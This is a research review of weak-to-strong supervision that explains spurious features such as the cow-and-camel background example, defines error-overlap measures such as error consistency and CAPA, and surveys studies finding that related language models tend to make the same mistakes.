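# Shared pretraining and shared spurious features in weak-to-strong supervision

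## Weak supervisors, strong students and spurious features

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels produced by a less capable model and becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. Both models are normally pretrained, meaning they have already trained at length on a large, general body of text or images. The shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model to one task is called fine-tuning. The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which a group at OpenAI wanted a present-day stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

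The training objective rewards the stronger model for reproducing the weaker one's predictions, including its mistakes. A model that met this objective perfectly would be exactly as good as its supervisor, so it can improve on the supervisor only by departing from the supervisor's predictions where they are wrong. Two models with similar pretraining may well make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for this improvement.

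### The procedure and its score

The experiment has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the supervisor on new examples and record its predictions. These predictions are the pseudolabels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the pseudolabels. This model is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, the level the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

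All three models then take the same test, scored against true labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, used four separate datasets: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for the test. The stopping set had only pseudolabels, because nobody would have true labels in the situation the experiment imitates.

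The weak-to-strong gain is the student's test score minus the supervisor's. The more common measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which divides that gain by the distance from supervisor to ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student gains 15 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0%. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only around 10% at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The training method also matters. On a similar preference task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reached a PGR of 23% after a week of tuning earlier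 methods by hand, and a team of AI agents then reached 97%. One of the agents' better methods brought no clear gain when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model.

PGR is meaningless when the supervisor and ceiling score nearly the same, and EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets for that reason. Pseudolabels can also contribute very little to a high PGR. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a test in which the supervisor scored 43.1%, the student 74.7% and the ceiling 81.2%, for a PGR of 83%. But the student already scored 73.8% before training on any pseudolabels. The paper's own measure, "recovery", starts from that earlier score and comes to 12%. Nearly all of the student's lead over the supervisor therefore came from pretraining, which is useful if pretraining favors the right features but becomes a problem when it favors a wrong one.

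### Cows, camels and backgrounds

The usual illustration of spurious features is a thought experiment popularised by *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network is trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it learned a simple rule that fitted its data, labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this failure in real recognition systems, which identified cows correctly on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

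The shape of the animal is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the correct label in every setting. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a feature is spurious if during training it carries information about the target beyond what the core feature carries, and after deployment it carries none. This definition fits weak supervision fairly well. If the animal's shape determines the true label, the background carries no further information about that label. But when the target is a pseudolabel from a supervisor that relies on backgrounds, the background is informative because it predicts the supervisor's mistakes.

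The minority group consists of the examples on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, here camels on grass and cows in the desert. A classifier that uses only the background gets all of these wrong, yet if they make up 5% of the test it still scores 95%. Because averages hide this failure, researchers score each combination of label and background separately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. An image model fine-tuned in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on the test but scored 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. Every training label was correct, and the model had fitted all of them, including those of the minority images. Correct labels therefore don't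 by themselves stop a model from relying on the background, and a weak supervisor has the further disadvantage that some of its labels are wrong.

Text data also contains spurious features. In the same study, one task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" and "nobody" hinted at the answer because they appear disproportionately in contradictions. Careful preparation does not reliably remove such features. Wen and colleagues tried hard to remove shortcuts from their test data, but their AI agents still found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and that identifying which model had written a piece of code helped predict whether the code was correct.

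### One camel on grass

Suppose the supervisor has trained on a few hundred labeled photographs, nearly all of them typical, and has learned to classify them by background. Given a photograph of a camel on grass, it outputs "cow", which becomes the pseudolabel.

The student trains on the same photograph. Suppose pretraining has made it rely mostly on the animal's shape, so that at first it gives "cow" a probability of 20%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, here about 1.6. Raising the probability to 90% would cut the loss to about 0.1, so training pushes the student towards "cow". The student can fit the label by memorizing this one picture, which helps with no other picture, or by giving more weight to grass, which also fits the hundreds of cows on pasture. If it learns the grass rule, it will repeat the supervisor's error on the next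 camel on grass. If the animal's shape is already easy for it to use and fine-tuning is short, it may keep relying on shape, leave this one label unfitted, and correctly classify the next camel, which the supervisor would get wrong.

The strength of the push depends on which examples the supervisor mislabels. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs, 50 of which are in the minority group, and mislabels 50 of the 1,000. The table shows how many pseudolabels the student would fail to match under each of two rules it could adopt.

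| Where the 50 wrong labels fall | Mismatches, animal rule | Mismatches, background rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random over all 1,000 photographs | 50 | about 95 |
| On the 50 minority photographs | 50 | 0 |

The supervisor is 95% accurate in both rows. Random errors follow no pattern across pictures, so the animal rule remains the best simple description of the labels, and a student that learns it averages the errors out, provided it does not train so long that it memorizes them. When the errors are systematic, a student that learns the rule behind them fits the labels better than one that identifies every animal correctly. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction. Their supervisors' errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and the researchers expected students to imitate systematic errors that are easy to learn. Their students did copy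 some of the supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the general principle in terms of capacity. The student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

A large model can easily represent a feature like grass, so what matters more in practice is the feature's salience, meaning how readily a pretrained model picks it up and uses it when fine-tuned on a small amount of data. In EleutherAI's reading, the pseudolabels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student can still end up nearer the truth because its pretraining acts as a prior that favors it. The prior is not guaranteed to favor the truth, least of all when the supervisor's heuristics came from the same pretraining.

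### What two models can share

"Shared pretraining" covers several kinds of overlap, and they do not always come together.

The models in the original OpenAI experiments shared a pretraining dataset and general architecture, but differed in size and in the amount of computation used to train them. If cows mostly appear with grass in that dataset, every model in the series was exposed to that association.

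Models in the same family share a developer, an architecture, similar training recipes and usually much of the same data. The supervisors and students in *Trust Functions* mostly come from the same family, such as OLMo2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues used a Qwen1.5 model to supervise a Qwen3 model, which is a later generation from the same developer. EleutherAI paired a small Qwen supervisor with a Llama 3 student from a different developer, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where one could be measured, so gains evidently do not require a common family. But it is hard to tell from these studies how much a shared family reduces the gains, because their tasks, model sizes and methods also differ.

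Models can also share starting weights, which is a closer tie than shared data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if their training began from separate random weights, even if both then trained on identical data. A supervisor and a student usually differ in size, so they cannot start from the same weights, but one can be derived from the other. The developer of Llama 3.2-3B, for example, made it by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B and training the result further. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image models of equal size and found that those fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights made similar mistakes and had similar internal features, while those trained from random weights did not. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*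 (2022) concludes from language tasks that fine-tuning one pretrained model can lead to a small set of different strategies.

The loosest tie is similarity in learned representations, the internal patterns of numbers into which a model turns its inputs. Even models with no common ancestor might arrive at similar ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world despite different data and architectures. If it is right, choosing a supervisor from another developer provides less independence than one would hope. The evidence is mixed. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they represent as close neighbors, but most of the trend in overall similarity disappears once researchers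 correct for chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, answer that the correction can cause this disappearance, and regard global convergence as an open question. Some of the measured similarity does not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.86 on a standard similarity index, while trained ones scored 0.61. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar mistakes, since two models can both encode grass and animal shape while only one relies on the grass.

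### When both models favor the background

Now suppose the background is easier than the animal for both the supervisor and the student to use. What in the training signal could lead the student to use the animal instead?

One candidate is the minority photographs that the supervisor labels correctly. In the example above, if the supervisor gets 20 of the 50 right, the animal rule fails to match 30 pseudolabels and the background rule fails to match 20, so the background rule still fits better. The animal rule fits better only when the supervisor is right on more than half of the minority group, and such a supervisor no longer relies very heavily on the background. Below half, the background rule fits the labels better than the animal rule does, so a push towards the animal has to come from the student's pretraining, which by assumption also favors the background.

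The mix of photographs also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) applies the cow and camel example to a weak and a strong model. Because the mix can differ between the two rounds of fine-tuning, the paper distinguishes the minority share in the supervisor's labeled data from the minority share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student.

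Mislabeled cows and camels are easy to fix, since anyone can look at the pictures and correct the labels. The experiment is meant for cases where nobody can do this. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, too much for people to judge reliably whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry about code that people can no longer parse. A human reviewer who takes tidy, well-commented code for safe code makes the same kind of mistake as the supervisor that relies on grass. The student may learn this habit easily, because models that learn from human writing are likely to be good at predicting human judgments. Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor may for this reason be a bigger problem with future models than in their own tests. Adding more reviewers does not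 help if they all share the habit. As Li and Cai show, comparing supervisors' disagreements does not expose an error they all share, and finding it takes clean labels, which are not available in these cases.

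## How overlap between two models' mistakes is measured

A measure of shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The simplest measure, the share of test items on which both models are right or both are wrong, does not do this. Accurate models agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. Two independent models at 50% accuracy agree on only half.

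### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced such a measure to compare image classifiers with people. They called it error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two human raters, to the question of whether each answer is right or wrong:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed term is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong. The expected term is the share that independent models with the same accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A k of 0 means the models overlap as much as chance predicts, and a k of 1 means they err on exactly the same items. A negative k means they tend to err on different items.

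Suppose two models with 90% accuracy take a test of 100 items. Each gets 10 items wrong, 5 of them in common, so exactly one model is wrong on 10 items and both are right on 85. Observed agreement is 0.90, and k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, it is as if the second model copied 44% of the first one's responses, right and wrong alike, and produced the rest independently.

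Another common statistic is the Pearson correlation of the errors, with each error coded as 1 and each correct answer as 0. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 and each model's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correlation is 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44, the same as k. The two statistics are equal when the models have the same accuracy. When the accuracies differ, k is closer to zero than the correlation is.

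That matters for weak-to-strong experiments, where the accuracies usually differ. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, a student is 90% accurate, and the supervisor makes every error that the student makes. Then k is only 0.29 and the correlation is 0.41, the highest values possible at these accuracies. A low k between a weak model and a strong one may therefore reflect only their difference in accuracy, so it helps to report k alongside the share of the student's errors that the supervisor also makes. In this example that share is 100%, compared with the 40% expected by chance.

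k is also less useful when models make few or no mistakes. If only one model is perfect, k is 0 however many mistakes the other makes, and if both are perfect, k is undefined. When accuracy is close to perfect, there are few errors to compare, so estimates are noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true k of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 items.

Unlike k, correlation also works for numerical answers, where a model can be wrong by a little or a lot, but it is then sensitive to outliers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares models' errors in rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors falls from 0.83 to about 0.65 under methods that limit the influence of extreme items.

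### CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different wrong answers. If one model calls a camel a cow and the other calls it a horse, they have both failed, but probably not for the same reason. Error consistency also ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed both things in a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the form of the equation above and replaces the two terms. For multiple-choice questions they are:

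observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

chance = m₁ · m₂ + (1 − m₁) · (1 − m₂) · average over questions of 1 / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all of a question's options. The observed term is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. In the chance term, m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The factor 1 / (n − 1) comes from assuming that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

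The two models that share 5 of their 10 errors illustrate the first change. Suppose the test has four options per question and each model puts all its probability on one option. CAPA is 0.46 if the models choose the same wrong option on all 5 shared errors, and 0.20 if they choose different wrong options on all 5. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases. CAPA stays above zero in the second case because both models are right on 85 items, more than the 81 expected by chance.

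The second change matters when models are unsure. With two options, a model that gives them 49% and 51% is nearly identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, but their top answers differ. A model at 99% and 1% has the same top answer as one at 51% and 49%, though it is far more confident. Computed from probabilities, the observed agreement is almost equal for the two pairs, at 0.50 and 0.51. However, uncertainty lowers the score even between identical models. If two copies of one model put 80% on the correct option of every two-option question, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.68, so their CAPA is 0. A low CAPA is therefore weak evidence that two unsure models work differently.

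When a task has only two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so CAPA reduces to error consistency if the models' probabilities are also unavailable. Both measures require true labels. CAPA's observed term can be computed from the models' outputs alone, but its chance term depends on the models' accuracy, which is unknown when only pseudolabels are available.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

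A simpler measure uses only the questions that both models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculate how often the models give the same wrong answer to these questions. If the two models above choose the same wrong option on 3 of their 5 shared errors, the rate is 60%.

The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong should be compared with the rate expected by chance. On a question with four options, two models guessing evenly among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. One of the datasets that Kim and colleagues used has between 3 and 10 options per question, mostly 10, and its baseline is 0.127. On a two-option task the rate is uninformative because there is only one wrong answer, so it is always 100%.

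The even baseline is often too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 80% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each. If two independent models both answered wrongly, they would then pick the same option 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the time, so a rate of 60% would be slightly below chance. To correct for this, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions while keeping its tendency to pick certain letters, which gave baselines of 0.27 to 0.38 across three comparisons. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead used the other 36 models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is.

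The second correction is stricter, but it can remove the shared error being studied. If every model learned from similar text to associate grass with cows, all of them will be prone to answering "cow" wrongly, and a baseline built from other models counts this shared mistake as chance agreement. The corrected score measures only how much more alike two models are than models in general. This is useful for choosing a varied set of models, but it doesn't measure how much error all of them share.

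The rate also doesn't measure how often the models fail together. Two models that both fail on only one question score 100% if they give the same wrong answer to it. Tieman and Markou deal with this by starting from all questions that at least one model gets wrong. The example has 15 such questions. Both models fail on 5 of them and give the same wrong answer on 3, so the combined score is 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.20. The first factor, the share of the 15 questions that both models get wrong, would be about 0.05 for independent models at this accuracy.

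### Similar outputs and similar representations

The measures above compare the models' outputs, but others compare their internal representations. Representational similarity analysis calculates how far apart each pair of inputs is inside one model, does the same for the other model, and correlates the two sets of distances. It requires access to the models' internals but no true labels, and it doesn't directly measure whether the models make the same mistakes.

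Similar representations don't reliably indicate similar mistakes, because two models can match internally and give different answers, or the reverse. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that the same answers can come from different representations in a two-layer linear network, which has representation W₁x and output W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output unchanged but can make the representation look completely different. They also trained a more realistic nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits, then rearranged its representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Conversely, replacing W₂ while keeping W₁ can change the outputs without changing the representation, so two models can both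 encode shape and grass while only one relies on the grass.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, pairs of language models had higher internal similarity on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). Untrained networks also score high on this index, so the difference may not mean much, but the index is clearly no stand-in for shared errors. Similarity also depends on the inputs compared. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found a similarity of about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbors. Two photographs of the same camel on different backgrounds may well be close neighbors, in which case an overall score would reveal little about how the models treat them.

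Under a stricter definition of similarity, similar representations do imply similar outputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Either one can then support the same predictions on any task, provided that the layers reading it are ideal. Similar outputs still don't imply similar representations, because two models can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details. However, the result only covers what a model could predict from its representation, and the last layer of a model that relies on grass is far from ideal.

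### Finding the cause of a shared error

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not show why two models make the same mistakes. Consider a test of 80 clear photographs, which both models always classify correctly, and 20 blurred ones, for which each model independently guesses cow or camel with equal probability. On average, each model gets 10 wrong and they share 5 of those mistakes, so k is about 0.44. This is the same value as in the first example, even though these models share no bias.

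Mistakes in the answer key can do the same. If the key is wrong on 5 of 100 items and both models answer those correctly, they appear to share 5 errors and to choose the same wrong answer each time, which raises CAPA and the rate of agreement when both are wrong. Ding gives a possible example, a question on which all four models tested answered D while the key listed B, but the models might equally have all learned the same misconception. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items for possible key errors, and removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. The key was therefore not the main cause there, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* still leaves both similar training text and the construction of the questions as possible explanations.

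*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives more weight to shared failures on easy items, because independent models rarely fail on these together. This partly corrects for shared failures on hard items, such as blurred photographs. It works less well if researchers judge difficulty by how many models fail, because a misleading feature that causes most models to fail then makes an easy item look hard.

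A more direct test is to change only the suspected cause and see whether the answers change. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, did this for the order of answer options, giving 24 language models the same 500 questions four times and moving each option to a new letter every time. Shared failures should stay with the question if the models lack some knowledge, but move with the letter if the models prefer one. The largest shared pattern beyond overall skill moved with the letter, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. Counting a question as correct only if a model gets it right in all four orders largely removes this effect, because a model guessing with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

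The same approach works for photographs. Each possible cause of a shared error calls for a different change.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | Put the same animal on another background | Both models' answers change with the background |
| Hard item | Take a clearer photograph of the same scene | Both models answer correctly |
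| Wrong answer key | Ask an expert to label the photograph again | The models' answers stay the same but now count as correct |
| Preference for an option position | Reorder the options | The chosen letter stays the same |

To test the camel on grass, one would cut out the camel and paste it onto sand. If both models switch from "cow" to "camel", the grass was responsible. Pasting can leave visible edges that themselves affect a model, so the comparison should include the same camel pasted onto a different patch of grass. Geirhos and colleagues used related pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, so that a model's answer indicates which of the two it followed. Wu and Khosla apply the idea to representations. They alter one property of the sentences given to one model, leave the other model's sentences unchanged, and measure how far the similarity between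 the two models' representations falls.

If a student's predictions change with the background after weak-to-strong training on pseudolabels, it may have learned to rely on the background from its supervisor or during pretraining. To tell which, researchers would have to run the test on a copy of the student fine-tuned on a small set of clean labels with balanced backgrounds, and compare the results with those of the student trained on pseudolabels.

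## Evidence that related models make the same mistakes

Several large studies have found that when two language models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing randomly. The studies also found somewhat more overlap between models that share a developer or a base model than between unrelated models. The cause is much less certain, and shared pretraining data is only one possible explanation.

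### Hundreds of models on the same questions

The broadest measurements come from Kim and colleagues, who analyzed three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. Both leaderboards use versions of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. For the third dataset, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well the resume fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs, and rated 450 of those pairs themselves.

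When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Agreement exceeded the random level for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM. These averages alone are not evidence that the models' training caused the agreement, because unrelated models also tend to choose the same wrong option when it seems plausible.

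Differences in agreement between pairs of models are more informative. All the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions, so tempting options raise agreement for all pairs and do not easily explain why some pairs agree more than others. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a pair's agreement from what the two models share. The table shows its main results for the two leaderboards, with effects in percentage points. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

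| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

A common origin matters more than accuracy on Hugging Face, but accuracy matters more on HELM. In the resume data, a shared developer adds only 0.02 to an error correlation of about 0.65, too little to distinguish from zero. On Hugging Face, agreement also falls by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in model size. A weak supervisor and a strong student differ in both size and accuracy, so they probably share fewer mistakes than two equally strong models from the same family would.

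Models with the "same base architecture" probably often share starting weights as well as a design, because many of the 349 models are outside users' adaptations of models that large developers released. The 7.6 points therefore combine the effects of design, data and weights.

Some pairs of models make almost identical mistakes. On HELM, when Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its Llama 3.1 70B language model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected, since the vision model builds on the language model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 reached 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Independent training is very unlikely to produce such a match, so the models probably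 have a common origin, unless the leaderboard's records contain a mix-up. Models from different developers therefore may not be independent.

### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

The link with accuracy is worrying because it suggests that better models will be worse at catching each other's mistakes. But the link could partly reflect which questions accurate models miss. They get the easy questions right, so the questions that two of them both miss disproportionately have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and any two models would tend to agree on these. Kim and colleagues mention the related limitation that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and more accurate models may prefer them.

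Goel and colleagues tested for the same trend in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure of agreement, with the other models in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer so that models derived from one another would not produce the trend. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and also within individual subject categories.

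Part of this rise may come from confidence, because CAPA is lower for unsure models and less accurate models may well be less sure. Other measures of similarity showed consistent trends, though less clearly than CAPA, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

They also made three checks, the first of which was for question difficulty. They ranked questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same average CAPA at every level, with a slight increase on the hardest questions. So the trend is not simply a result of capable models failing on harder questions. However, this ranking cannot distinguish difficult questions from those that models get wrong because of a shared misconception.

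The second check compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on examples of requests and responses. CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among the instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. Confidence could again explain the result instead, because, as Ding notes, training after pretraining can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer. That would raise CAPA between two models even if they made the same mistakes as before.

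The third check concerned architecture. Nearly all the models were transformers, but the Falcon3 family also includes a version built on Mamba, a different architecture. Goel and colleagues compared the transformer and Mamba versions of Falcon3 with each other and with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two transformers from other developers with similar accuracy. The table gives the CAPA of each pair.

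| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most similar pair, although one is a transformer and the other a Mamba model. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models diverse. But in all four comparisons with Llama and Mistral, the Mamba model is less similar to them than the Falcon transformer is, and after instruction tuning its CAPA with them is less than half the transformer's. A different architecture may therefore remove some of the overlap, although one Mamba model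 is too few to be sure.

### Measurements on newer models

The pattern persists in models from 2025 and 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 75%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%.

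The 87% is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If the 87% counts pairs of models, random guessing would give one third. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would average 67%. Manrique and colleagues attribute many of the shared errors to tempting wrong options, which would raise the chance level in either case.

They also report that the models cluster by capability, not by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the clustering uses agreement on all answers, including correct ones, and strong models often agree simply because both are right. Even if they erred independently, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions, compared with 70% for Opus and Sonnet. The clusters are therefore weak evidence that sharing a developer has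 no effect on mistakes.

Ding's comparison has a better baseline but far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models each repeatedly answered 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Ding took each model's most frequent answer and calculated the chance level by shuffling the wrong answers.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Chance level | p-value |
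|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of at least this much agreement if the models agreed only by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first two results are significant and the third is not. All three rows use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not independent confirmations. On the shared errors, GPT-4.1 repeated its wrong answer in about 85% of samples on average and the Claude models in about 78%, so asking the same model again would seldom have exposed the mistake.

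In two comparisons, models' errors were more correlated within families than across them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation on a mix of easier benchmarks was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares errors in true-or-false judgments read from the internal activity of open models. The gap there was wider, at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

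Models from the same family can still agree very closely. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement beyond chance, whether or not the answers are right. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 when compared with a second set of its own answers and 0.203 with Claude Opus 5. Only one of 153 pairs of different models agreed more than GPT-5.4 did with itself, and both models in that pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, came from Google.

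The difference in error correlation between related and unrelated models is generally small, and there are two possible explanations. Developers may all train on so much of the same web text that being in the same family adds little correlation. Or most of the correlation may come from the questions and would appear between any two models, whatever their training. Comparing families cannot distinguish these explanations.

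### Shared errors that come from the test

Every model gets some questions wrong for reasons unrelated to any shared bias. Manrique and colleagues examined their ten hardest questions. Two required a document missing from the prompt. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and models tend to choose a concrete option instead. One depended on a court ruling that the researchers place after the end of the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The rest had problems such as ambiguous wording or contested doctrine. But all 15 models failed together on only five of the 305 questions, so questions that no model could answer account for few of the shared errors.

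Chen found a larger group of such questions in mathematics. All 67 models in an expanded pool, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicts only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each err on half of all questions. If their errors are independent, all three fail on one question in eight. If the third model instead errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail on one question in four.

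The 17 problems could reflect a shared gap in ability, but errors in the answer key would produce the same result, as would a grading program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. Chen had to regrade the answers because an earlier program had misread wordy responses, lowering Llama-4-Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points.

Faulty answer keys also distort the trend with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and the models answer all of these correctly. These questions make up 4% of the apparent errors for a model that scores 50%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. Two accurate models will therefore appear to share more mistakes even if their real mistakes are unrelated. Faulty keys would not easily explain why models from the same developer agree more than other models of equal accuracy.

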